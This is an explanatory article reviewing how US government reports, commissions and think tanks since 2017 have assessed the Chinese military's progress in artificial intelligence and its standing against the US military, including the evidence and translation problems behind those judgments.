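# Western assessments of Chinese military AI and how it compares with that of the United States

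## What is being compared, and why it is hard to see

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is the world's largest military by number of active troops. Since 2017, US government agencies, commissions, think tanks and scholars have tried to establish how far it has progressed with artificial intelligence (AI) and whether it leads, matches or trails the US military. Military AI is software that perceives, predicts, recommends or acts for military purposes. The term covers both a program that forecasts which spare parts a brigade will need next month and a drone that picks its own target. The assessments disagree, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because they often compare different things.

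### The PLA and its three stages of modernization

Xi Jinping, China's leader, commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs it. The PLA consists of ground forces, a navy, an air force and a Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles, along with support arms for logistics, information networks, cyber operations and space. PLA planners measure all of this against a "strong enemy", by which they mean the United States, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest of the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

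Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three stages. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organization RAND, explains them roughly as follows. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization means using information technology to collect data from those weapons and connect them to each other. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the resulting mass of data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. On a warship, the three stages correspond very roughly to the hull and missiles, the data link to headquarters, and the software that sorts the incoming data.

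The stages overlap. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing now wants progress on all three at once. But AI still depends on the other two, because a brigade with old radios and few sensors gives even an excellent algorithm little data to work with.

Western assessments often cite three dates in Xi's timetable. By 2027 the PLA is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". By 2035 it is to have basically completed its modernization, and by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it is to be a "world-class" force. None of these goals comes with a test that an outsider could apply. The Department of War complains that China has never published the main requirements of the 2027 goal, and infers them from PLA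 texts. In the body of its report, it writes that the goal "likely" requires being able to prevail in a conflict at acceptable cost, "probably" one over Taiwan. In the executive summary, it states without qualification that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The 2027 goal is also not specific to AI, since intelligentization is one of its three parts. Wang and colleagues interpret the 2049 goal as matching or exceeding the US military, though the Chinese slogan does not name a rival.

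Progress towards these goals has been uneven. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, found that the Pentagon's account describes both disruption and progress, and that purges of senior officers have not stopped the push towards 2027. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, points out that Beijing's five-year plan of March 2026 was the first under Xi to include unmanned and intelligent warfare. The plan also repeats many older goals, which Tang takes as a sign that past reforms fell short.

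### The 2017 national AI plan

On July 20, 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan did more than any other document to make AI a matter of rivalry between the two countries, though it was largely about the civilian economy. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and as a means of protecting national security, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the advanced world level and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some technologies, with an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the "world's primary AI innovation center", with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

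Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 target "attention-grabbing" and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any target. In the plan's one short section on defence, the State Council asked for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment, and for technology to pass in both directions between civilian and military laboratories, a policy that Beijing calls military-civil fusion. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

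The translators of China's AI plan interpreted it differently in their joint commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers compared it to a list for Santa, and thought foreign readers had focused on the military when the plan had several other purposes, such as holding down healthcare costs. Elsa Kania saw a detailed agenda with substantial funding, and thought China might surpass the United States. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally. They observed that a Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users and still be unable to sell the same service in other languages. This problem is worse for military AI, because its applications have even less in common.

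### Capability, intent and standing

Arguments about the PLA and AI often conflate three questions: what the PLA can do with AI now (capability), what its leaders want from it (intent), and how the PLA compares with the US military on some stated measure (standing). Analysts disagree about whether those leaders want dominance, parity or only an offset to particular American strengths. The 2030 goal is some evidence of intent, but it does not show what software a PLA brigade has.

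The relative standing of the two militaries is the hardest thing to establish from the evidence, because it requires knowledge of both and a measure that applies to both. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) judged it difficult to get a comprehensive picture of where each military stands, "let alone conduct a direct comparison between the two".

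The answers can also change independently. The PLA could improve every year and still fall further behind if the US military improved faster. Or it could trail on every measure and still have enough AI to achieve its main goal in waters close to its own coast. The Department of War says the PLA regards itself as the weaker side and looks for ways to offset a stronger opponent's advantages. For planners who think this way, catching up is not essential. Testimony that China is behind therefore does not imply that it is harmless, nor does a warning about a dangerous new Chinese system show that China is ahead.

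### Five senses of leading

Even with capability and intent set aside, "who leads in military AI?" has at least five meanings:

- Inventing the technology: devising the methods and building the best models first.
- Having the inputs: more or better chips, data, trained people and money.
- Fielding systems: having working AI in the hands of ordinary units, beyond prototypes and trials.
- Integrating them into command and training: getting the output to the commander who needs it, in time, and having staffs who have practised with it and know when to distrust it.
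- Gaining an advantage in war: changing the result against a particular opponent, in a particular place.

The list runs roughly from the laboratory to the battlefield, and a lead at the top does not necessarily produce a lead further down. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, in training AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, American inventions were contributing to Chinese military AI. At the other end of the list, a military can be well equipped without being ready to fight. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) treats its readiness for battle as a question that needs its own study, with separate chapters on joint operations and on fighting at sea,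 in the air and on land.

One military use of AI is finding ships in satellite images. A program trained on thousands of labelled pictures marks the shapes that look like ships and sorts tankers from destroyers. Analysts or other software check the result against radar and radio signals, and someone passes the ship's position to a unit that can act on it.

Suppose an American university published the detection method, so the United States leads in invention. China might lead in inputs because it has more satellite passes over the western Pacific and more labelled images from there. The US military might lead in fielding because it has installed the software at more of its intelligence centres. In this hypothetical but plausible case, both governments could truthfully claim to be winning.

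Integration is mostly a matter of speed. Ten minutes after it was last seen, a warship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles, an area of about 80 square nautical miles. After an hour it could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles, an area 36 times as large. A slightly worse detector whose output reaches the missile crew in ten minutes may well be more useful than an excellent one whose output waits an hour for another headquarters to approve it. There is some evidence that the PLA has trouble with this. In a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the Department of War expects the PLA to have the sensors to check what its long-range strikes had hit, but probably to struggle to coordinate the work quickly enough to recommend a second strike. Many of the targets in that campaign, such as air bases, are fixed, and delays matter more against ships because they move.

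In a war over Taiwan, the same ship-detection software could be very useful to one side and not very useful to the other, because they would be looking for different ships. The PLA would need to find a handful of American carriers somewhere in the Pacific, while US forces would need to pick out landing ships among heavy traffic in a strait roughly a hundred miles wide. Each side would also try to fool the other's software with decoys, jamming and radio silence.

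### Why AI resists counting

Analysts can start comparing navies by counting ships, but with AI there is often nothing to count. Stokes warned the commission that the subject is mostly intangible, changes quickly, and on the Chinese side is still "shrouded in secrecy". Logistics, intelligence analysis and command tools consist mainly of software, which satellite photographs cannot show. Drones are easier to see, but analysts can infer little about their autonomy from the lack of a crew. Some uncrewed aircraft do nothing without a remote pilot, others could in principle navigate, choose targets and fire unaided, and there is no universal scale for the levels in between. A software update could make a hundred drones much more autonomous overnight without changing how they look in photographs.

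Military AI also has no natural unit of measurement. In its coverage of the Pentagon's 2025 report, DefenseScoop (2025) listed Chinese military investment in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. There is no obvious way to weigh software that forecasts demand for spare parts against a drone swarm. Stokes likens AI to electricity, which has uses throughout an economy and an army, and militaries are not ranked by their number of electrical systems.

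The two militaries also define their terms differently. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The PLA's term, intelligentization, also covers quantum computing, big data and other emerging technologies, according to Stokes, so a count of "intelligentized" projects would include work that the Pentagon would not classify as AI. Bresnick adds that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps the definitions vague. Analysts who substitute American categories risk mirror-imaging, the assumption that another military thinks and organizes as their own does.

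What outsiders do learn can quickly go out of date. In February 2024 Stokes wrote that the Strategic Support Force, the PLA's service for space, cyber and electronic warfare, appeared to control most of the military's AI resources. Within three months Beijing had dissolved the force and divided its work among new arms for information, cyberspace and space.

### The evidence outsiders have

US official judgments may draw on classified intelligence, which gives them a breadth that private researchers lack, but readers seldom see what the judgments are based on.

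Chinese military writings are plentiful and public. Bresnick worked from 130 journal articles, and Wang and colleagues from more than 100. These writings are good evidence of what Chinese officers and engineers hope for and worry about, but weaker evidence of what units do. Both studies include warnings about this. An author may not know about secret programmes or may not be free to discuss them, and academic debate may have little to do with operational practice.

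Purchase records give more direct evidence about equipment. A request for proposal shows what some part of the PLA wanted, and a contract award shows what it agreed to buy, but neither shows that the product worked. Spending estimates and counts of chips, research papers, leading models and skilled people mainly measure invention and inputs, and much of what they cover is civilian. Sightings of systems at parades, in exercises or in combat are the closest thing to direct evidence of fielding, but images show the outside of a system, not any AI it may contain.

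## What US government reports and commissions have concluded since 2017

Four bodies have produced most of the US government's public judgments on China and AI since 2017: the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They agree that China wants to lead the world in AI and is improving quickly. But most of their published assessments of where China ranks cover its AI industry or its technology in general. They have published fewer judgments about the software in PLA units, and those are much more cautious.

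### How the reports are made

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000, Congress required the Pentagon to report annually on China's military, in classified and unclassified versions. The reports must cover the "current and probable future course" of the PLA's military-technological development over the next 20 years, which gives the Pentagon a reason to write at length about Chinese goals. Congress did not ask for a ranking against US forces, which partly explains why the reports seldom contain one.

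The December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's China Military Power Report, still the latest a year later, is the 25th. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that it concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the analysis and background included in earlier years. This makes the editions hard to compare. If a statement about AI disappears, the Pentagon may have changed its assessment or may only have shortened the report.

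The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes an annual threat assessment, usually in time for congressional hearings. It covers the whole world in a few dozen pages, so it devotes only a paragraph or two to Chinese AI and gives almost no evidence for its conclusions.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission works more openly. Congress created it in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security and to recommend laws. For its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the commission held six public hearings, heard 50 expert witnesses and posted the transcripts online, so outsiders can follow much of the reasoning. But because the commissioners have to recommend something every year, they have a reason to look for problems that Congress can fix.

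Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for US intelligence analysis, equates "likely" or "probable" with a chance of 55 to 80 percent. The Department of War uses similar terms when it interprets the 2027 goal. It judges that the goal "likely" requires the PLA to be able to prevail in a war, and that the war is "probably" one over Taiwan. If the department also uses the directive's scale and the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is between 30 and 64 percent. That would be weak support for the unqualified statement in the executive summary.

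The Department writes that the PLA is "almost certainly working to further augment its wargaming capabilities" with AI. "Almost certainly" refers only to the effort, and the resulting wargames could still be poor.

Readers cannot check the classified sources. A sentence beginning "the PLA probably" may rest on an intercepted conversation or on an article in a Chinese military newspaper, and the Department usually does not say which. The published numbers can also be hard to reconcile. In one passage the Department counts more than 359 Chinese intelligence and surveillance satellites as of January 2024. A few pages later it adds 67 launched during that year and gives a total of more than 500, although 359 and 67 make 426. The two passages may define these satellites differently, but the Department does not explain the discrepancy, and AI programs are much harder to count than satellites.

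The Pentagon's tone on China has changed with the administration. Under President Biden, it called China its "pacing challenge". The preface to the December 2025 report, published under President Trump, describes relations with China as "stronger than they have been in many years" and adds, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted the departure from the language of recent editions. Yet the executive summary still warns that China's buildup has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", and Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) focused on that warning. The report can be quoted as either a softening or an alarm, and its friendlier preface is weak evidence that the Pentagon has revised its view of the PLA.

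### A shrinking lead, 2017 to 2020

The Pentagon published its 2017 report in June, about six weeks before the State Council issued the national AI plan. In November, the Review Commission listed unmanned and AI-equipped weapons, hypersonic missiles and railguns among the advanced weapons China was seeking.

In the January 2019 *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats forecast that the innovations behind military and economic strength would increasingly originate outside the United States as the "overall US lead in science and technology" shrank. He was referring to all of science and technology, including AI, and he assumed that the United States was still ahead.

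That June the Review Commission held a hearing on China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, testified that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. Ding argued that the US had structural advantages in research quality and in the basic layers of the industry, such as chips, and that counts of Chinese papers and companies tended to hide these advantages. The testimony did not bind the commissioners, but they heard the case against a Chinese lead when the idea of such a lead was popular in Washington.

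In September 2020 the Pentagon made perhaps the boldest comparison in the series, writing that China was "already ahead of the United States in certain areas". It named shipbuilding, land-based conventional ballistic and cruise missiles, and integrated air defence, but not AI.

The Pentagon could give numbers for ships and missiles, but it had no such count for AI and did not claim to have one. The Chinese navy had about 350 ships and submarines, against about 293 for the US Navy. China also had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, a class that a treaty with Moscow had prevented the United States from building for three decades. These counts leave out a lot (American ships are on average much larger), but readers can see what they measure and argue about it.

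### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body of 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. As deputy secretary of defence, Work had set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI.

In their interim report of November 2019, the commissioners worried that America's role as the world's leading innovator was under threat. In their final report of March 2021, they wrote much more bluntly that China had "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" as the world's AI leader within the next decade if current trends did not change. They also called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications".

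The first is a conditional forecast for the decade to about 2031. The second describes the situation in 2021 and goes further than anything Coats wrote in 2019. Both are about AI in general. The Chinese applications that impressed foreign observers at the time included face recognition for city police, and a country can be very good at that without having AI that is much use to a missile crew.

The commissioners discussed the PLA more briefly. They wrote that China saw AI as a way to offset American superiority in conventional forces by leapfrogging to a new generation of technology, and gave as an example its investment in drone swarms that could contest US naval supremacy. The final report therefore describes China as aiming both to lead in AI overall and to use military AI to offset US conventional strength. Later citations often mention only the aim of overall leadership.

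The best-known sentence in the final report comes from Schmidt and Work's opening letter, which says "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They were measuring US forces against what they thought the future would require. A military can fall short of that standard and still be ahead of every rival, so the sentence does not establish that the PLA was better prepared.

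### The threat assessments, 2021 to 2025

In April 2021, a month after the commission's final report, the US intelligence agencies wrote that China "increasingly is a near-peer competitor", meaning that it was slightly behind the United States. They were describing economic, military and technological competition as a whole, and did not rate AI separately.

The agencies' 2024 assessment was more specific, describing Chinese AI companies as already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. This is about as close as the agencies have come in public to saying that China leads in AI, but these companies' main customers were police forces and city governments. Some of the methods carry over to military use. Software that follows a car from one street camera to the next resembles software that follows a vehicle in drone video. But cameras in a Chinese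 city film familiar objects from fixed positions with nobody jamming the signal, while an enemy would deliberately make conditions worse.

The 2025 assessment turned from China's standing in AI to its aims. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". They could easily be confident that China had a 2030 goal, because the State Council had published one eight years earlier. But the Chinese plan's stated goal is to become the primary centre of AI innovation, and it does not mention displacing any country. The aim of displacing the United States is the agencies' interpretation, though a reasonable one.

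The agencies wrote in 2025 that the PLA probably planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to produce deceptive messages and fake news and to imitate real people. This assessment describes a probable plan and does not show that the PLA has a working capability.

### The Pentagon's later reports

The Pentagon's reports became more detailed about Chinese military ideas. The 2021 edition described "intelligentized warfare" as the expanded use of AI and other advanced technology at every level of war. The 2022 edition added Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, a concept that PLA writers had begun to discuss in 2021. As the Department of War described it in December 2025, the PLA would connect its sensors and command posts in one network, use big data and AI to find weak points in the American military, and quickly combine forces from different services against them. The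 concept describes what PLA planners would like to be able to do, but the Department expects the PLA to struggle to coordinate repeat strikes on Taiwan.

The 2024 edition drew mostly on Chinese writings in its discussion of generative AI. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon said PLA authors were interested in deepfakes because the new models might make up for a shortage of skilled staff. PLA researchers had complained that the military lacked people with the foreign languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda. The passage also listed Chinese companies developing the technology, including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei.

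In December 2025 the Department assessed specific systems that Chinese manufacturers had advertised in 2024, many of them at the Zhuhai air show. These included a model of a two-seat fighter meant to control drones, truck-mounted drone launchers, and aircraft carrying pods of drones to release in flight. The Department found that the AI features were either "aspirational", such as advanced swarming, or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". Chinese firms also advertised unmanned systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and to coordinate with each other. According to the Department, these generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer by remote control or provide extensive inputs.

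This is one of the most useful passages on AI in the series, because the Department says what it looked at and what the machines could not yet do. The displays could still mislead in either direction, since exhibitors at an air show exaggerate but also leave their best military equipment at home. The Department also did not put American drones through the same review, though many of them have remote pilots too and US manufacturers also tend to exaggerate in their advertising. "Modest" is therefore a judgment against what the Chinese firms advertised, and it does not establish which military has the better drones.

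The Department saw more practical progress elsewhere. It said the PLA was "investing in and fielding" new satellite technologies, including automated detection and tracking from low orbit, which is close to the ship-finding task described earlier. It did not specify whether the tracking uses AI, how well it works, or which parts were already in the field. It reported that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had used AI to scout networks, deceive people into giving them access, and refine their commands. It also noted that AI and unmanned systems were appearing more often in PLA exercises, but that the PLA was "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for intelligentized warfare. Without settled doctrine, commanders may still find uses for a technology, but it is difficult to train a whole force to use it.

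The Department was clear that China trailed in hardware. It reported that limited access to high-performance AI chips constrained China's AI sector in 2024, and that the West was ahead in the most advanced GPUs, the processors developers use to train large AI models. The Department listed five ways China was trying to get around the problem: making better use of weaker chips, stockpiling, buying through shell companies, building up its own industry, and acquiring foreign expertise by legal and illegal means.

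The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes China's aims differently in different chapters. In the chapter on emerging technology, the Pentagon writes that China "seeks to dominate" a range of fields that matter for future military innovation. In the chapter on strategy, it interprets "strategic counterbalance", one of the PLA's three strategic capabilities for 2027, as a way for the weak to offset the strong. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since a country may hope to dominate a technology because its military is behind. But quoting only one of the chapters would misrepresent what the Pentagon thinks China wants.

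### What the Pentagon found about language models

The Department wrote that China's commercial and academic developers had made progress on large language models during 2024, including versions trained to reason step by step, and that this had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models. It listed three military uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for commanders and staff, and tailoring fake content to particular audiences.

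The judgment is about standing, and it has a clear direction. It also has three restrictions that are easy to lose in retelling. A narrower gap is still a gap, and the Department described the US models as "currently leading the field". The models belonged to companies and universities. And the period was 2024, although the report came out on December 23, 2025. A year is a very long time in this field, so even on publication day the sentence was of little use as a guide to the current models of either country. (The reasons for the progress are also in dispute: in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put much of it down to capabilities extracted from American models.)

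The Department wrote that military-civil fusion links these models to the PLA. Conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks bring civilian AI researchers together with the military, and the Department wrote that they give the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems".

"Opportunity" is accurate, but it is a weaker claim than many readers seem to notice. The PLA can probably get a good Chinese model easily, because developers release many for anyone to download. Its engineers then have to run the model on computers cut off from the internet, connect it to military data that may be incomplete or badly labelled, and keep it from inventing facts about enemy ships. Staff officers also have to learn when to believe it. Each of these steps can fail or take years, and the Department does not claim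 in this passage that any PLA unit had completed them.

The US military faces the same steps, and in its case there is at least some evidence of deployment. In December 2025, the month of the report, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer commercial AI models to millions of its personnel, beginning with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reported mixed reviews and many questions from users. Giving personnel a chatbot for office work is not the same as putting AI into a command post, but it is observable deployment, and the Department's passage on Chinese language models describes nothing equivalent for the PLA.

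### The Review Commission up to November 2026

The Review Commission has usually emphasized the pace of China's progress more than its position relative to the United States. In one earlier annual report, as summarized by SpaceNews, the commission described China as devoting "unprecedented" resources to modernizing its military and seeking breakthroughs in areas including AI. In November 2024, SpaceNews reported, it called for urgent measures against China's rapid advances in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space. The most famous of its 32 recommendations was a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence. Describing China's advances as rapid does not establish how far behind it started or how fast the United States was moving.

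The hearings have been more measured than the headlines. Stokes complained to this commission in February 2024 about the secrecy around Chinese military AI, a problem that affects the commissioners' own conclusions as much as anyone else's.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, devotes a chapter to China's "bid to control the AI stack", which runs from chips to finished models. The commissioners' main finding about how China compares with the United States was that it was behind in computing power. Chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon still lagged those from the American firms Nvidia and AMD. China also trailed in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced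 chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commissioners as calling the resulting gap "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips".

Headlines, including AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), focused on the PLA's attempts to get Nvidia chips despite those controls. The commissioners linked these attempts directly to intelligentization. The attempts are evidence of ambition, since the PLA is going to some trouble to get the chips, but also of weakness, since a military content with Huawei's products would have less reason to seek Nvidia's.

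It is harder to say how much the computing gap matters to the PLA. The gap mainly affects the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of top chips. Using a trained model takes far fewer. *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models reduce the computing that users need, and that China's factories generate a growing stream of data as they adopt AI. For these reasons, it warns, even successful controls on chips for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. The paper is about manufacturing, but a similar argument could apply to a military program that spots ships or schedules repairs, provided that the PLA can gather good data from its own units. Gathering such data is probably harder for a brigade than for a factory manager.

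### What changed and what was repeated

The table compares the main judgments. In the last column, "none published" means that the body gave little or no evidence for its conclusion on AI.

| Year | Body | Standing | Aims | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Director of National Intelligence | US lead in science and technology shrinking | No ranking of China's military aims for AI | None published |
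| 2020 | Pentagon | China ahead in shipbuilding, land-based missiles and air defence; AI not listed | "World-class" military by 2049 | Ship and missile counts |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | "AI peer in many areas", leader in some applications | World AI leadership; military offset | Chinese plans, talent and investment |
| 2021 | Intelligence agencies | "Near-peer" overall | To challenge the US in several arenas | None published |
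| 2024 | Intelligence agencies | Chinese firms lead in recognition and surveillance | World leadership in science and technology | None published |
| 2025 | Intelligence agencies | US still the power to displace | AI leadership by 2030 | None published |
| 2025 | Department of War | Language-model gap narrower; behind in top chips; advertised military AI "modest" or "aspirational" | To dominate key technologies; to offset US strength | Air show displays, research papers, chip stockpiles |
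| 2026 | Review Commission, quoted by Stan | "Substantial" gap in computing power | Intelligentization with the help of US chips | Chip comparisons, use of data centres abroad |

Between 2019 and 2021, official assessments went from describing a shrinking American lead to describing China as a peer or near-peer. Some of this shift probably reflected a real change in the two countries' positions. Some of it came from a change of author and subject, because Coats was writing about science and technology as a whole and Schmidt and Work's commission about AI.

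The Pentagon's December 2025 report differs more clearly from its predecessor, which had mostly relayed PLA authors' hopes for generative AI. This time the Pentagon compared the performance of Chinese and American models and distinguished what Chinese arms makers advertised from what their products did. It judged that China was closer to the United States in models but behind in chips, and that the drones on show were unimpressive. The Review Commission also found in November 2026 that China was behind in chips. That finding is compatible with the Pentagon's judgment on models, because Chinese developers can close in on American models while using worse hardware.

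Other passages recur in edition after edition with little new evidence. They give China's goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049, its 2030 target for AI, and the Chinese theory of intelligentized warfare. The Pentagon is right to include these because Congress asked for the PLA's probable future course. But repeating them adds no evidence, and someone who reads several editions in a row can easily feel that the case has grown stronger.

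The order of presentation can have a similar effect. In the executive summary of the December 2025 report, the Department mentions military AI only in part of one sentence on page 6, where it writes that China "continues to accelerate" the technology's development. Its finding that the advertised AI was either aspirational or modest is on page 62.

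## What Chinese military writings are taken to say about China's aims

US agencies and think tanks base much of what they write about the PLA's aims on Chinese speeches, doctrine, textbooks, newspaper essays and journal papers. Anyone who reads Chinese can check much of this evidence, which makes it more open than intelligence reporting. But careful readers have drawn three different conclusions from it. Some think China wants dominance, using AI to surpass the US military. Some think it wants parity by the middle of the century. Others think it mainly wants an asymmetric offset, using AI to neutralize particular American strengths, such as aircraft carriers and satellites, even if the US military remained stronger overall.

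### Which texts count

Specialists rank Chinese texts by how far they bind the PLA. Party congress reports, five-year plans and Xi's speeches are at the top. Next are the military strategic guidelines, China's highest military strategy, which the Central Military Commission does not publish. The Department of War says the commission last updated them in 2019 and probably began revising them again in late 2022. Doctrine comes below the guidelines, and the Department places Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, the PLA's concept for finding weak points in American forces, between the two. The main doctrinal text is an outline for joint operations that the PLA released on a trial basis in November 2020, and dozens of more specific texts are still coming out.

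The order of authority is less settled further down. The PLA's academies publish textbooks, of which *The Science of Military Strategy* is the best known. Specialists often treat the 2013 edition as the most authoritative, but Elsa Kania, one of the translators of China's 2017 AI plan, has argued that the 2015 and 2017 versions deserve more attention. Essays in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and papers in technical journals carry less weight than the textbooks, and how much they carry depends largely on who wrote them.

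The most authoritative texts are usually the least detailed. Xi's goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049 apply to the whole force, but each is about a sentence long. An analyst in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, writes that the ambiguous wording leaves the PLA room to set its own agendas and timelines. A brigade officer's essay may describe a missile strike step by step, but it isn't binding on anyone else.

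Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". They recommended also reading what officers and people in the defence industry write. This seems sensible, though an officer who writes about AI may want a promotion or a bigger budget.

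Almost none of the highest-ranked sources discuss intelligentized warfare. The 2019 defence white paper and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 both refer to the idea, but neither provides the official definitions that Bresnick said were lacking. Analysts have to rely on thousands of commentaries and articles whose authors may disagree. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by CNA, a research organization best known for its work for the US Navy, describes the PLA as still forming its view of the future battlefield. An essay from those years may well describe an idea that the PLA later dropped.

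### What translation can change

A translator's choice of adjective can make China's aims look larger or smaller. DigiChina translated the State Council's goal for 2030 as becoming the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation. Kania (2017), who had also worked on that translation, used "premier" in *Battlefield Singularity*. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal could be to become "a major AI innovation centre", one of several rather than the leading one.

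The goal for 2049 has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues translate it as a "world-class, first-tier military", but a first-tier military can be in the top group without leading it. Specialists have not settled the matter. *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (Frohman and Rausch, 2025) lists the Party's vision of a "world-class" force among the key questions of a 2024 conference on the PLA.

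Even the word "intelligentization" is a choice of translation. The official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper used "smart". Kania preferred the clumsier word, partly because it shows the parallel with "informatization". That is a good reason, but "intelligentization" also sounds like a programme to transform a whole army, whereas "smart" makes most readers think of a gadget.

### Kania's case that the American lead was closing

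Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* was among the earliest detailed studies of the PLA and AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in November 2017, four months after China released its national AI plan. Kania worked from Chinese government plans, press reports, patents, technical papers and articles by military and civilian scholars.

Many of these authors believed that the form of war was about to change, and two foreign examples had impressed them. In spring 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and PLA strategists held seminars on what this meant for military command. They also followed the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve the American military edge with AI, robotics and related technology. Several studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research project of the mid-2000s that tried to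 predict how a battle would develop and offer the commander options.

The "singularity" in Kania's title comes from Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen imagined a point when combat moves too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then supervise machines without approving each action.

Kania mainly argued that the PLA's aims were becoming more ambitious. Since the 1990s it had concentrated on "trump card" weapons to use against American weak points. Jiang Zemin, who then chaired the Central Military Commission, wanted the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". Kania argued that with AI, the PLA had begun to look for fields in which the United States did not yet have a decisive advantage, and hoped to "overtake, rather than just catch up with or match" American progress. Kania expected the PLA to keep the older approach alongside the new one, with weapons such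 as drone swarms that could overwhelm a US carrier's defences.

Kania wrote that the United States remained ahead in AI "for the time being" but was unlikely to keep a decisive advantage in the long term. China still lagged in cutting-edge research. Yet Kania called China "a true peer competitor" in the conclusion, while writing more carefully in the executive summary that China "sees itself as close to catching up". The second statement describes only China's view of itself, which could be wrong.

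Most of the evidence that the American lead was shrinking was civilian. By 2014 Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans were, and Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, an image recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017. However, LinkedIn data showed about 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and only 50,000 in China, although LinkedIn had relatively few Chinese users. None of these figures measured the software in PLA units, where Kania found only "speculation and experimentation". Eight years later, the Department of War found that the gap in language models had narrowed but the United States still led. That fits the forecast about AI in general but does not settle the part about military AI.

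Kania acknowledged that the study was "somewhat speculative". The PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy, its officers probably disagreed with each other, and its services might cite intelligentization when competing for funding.

### Overtaking on the curve

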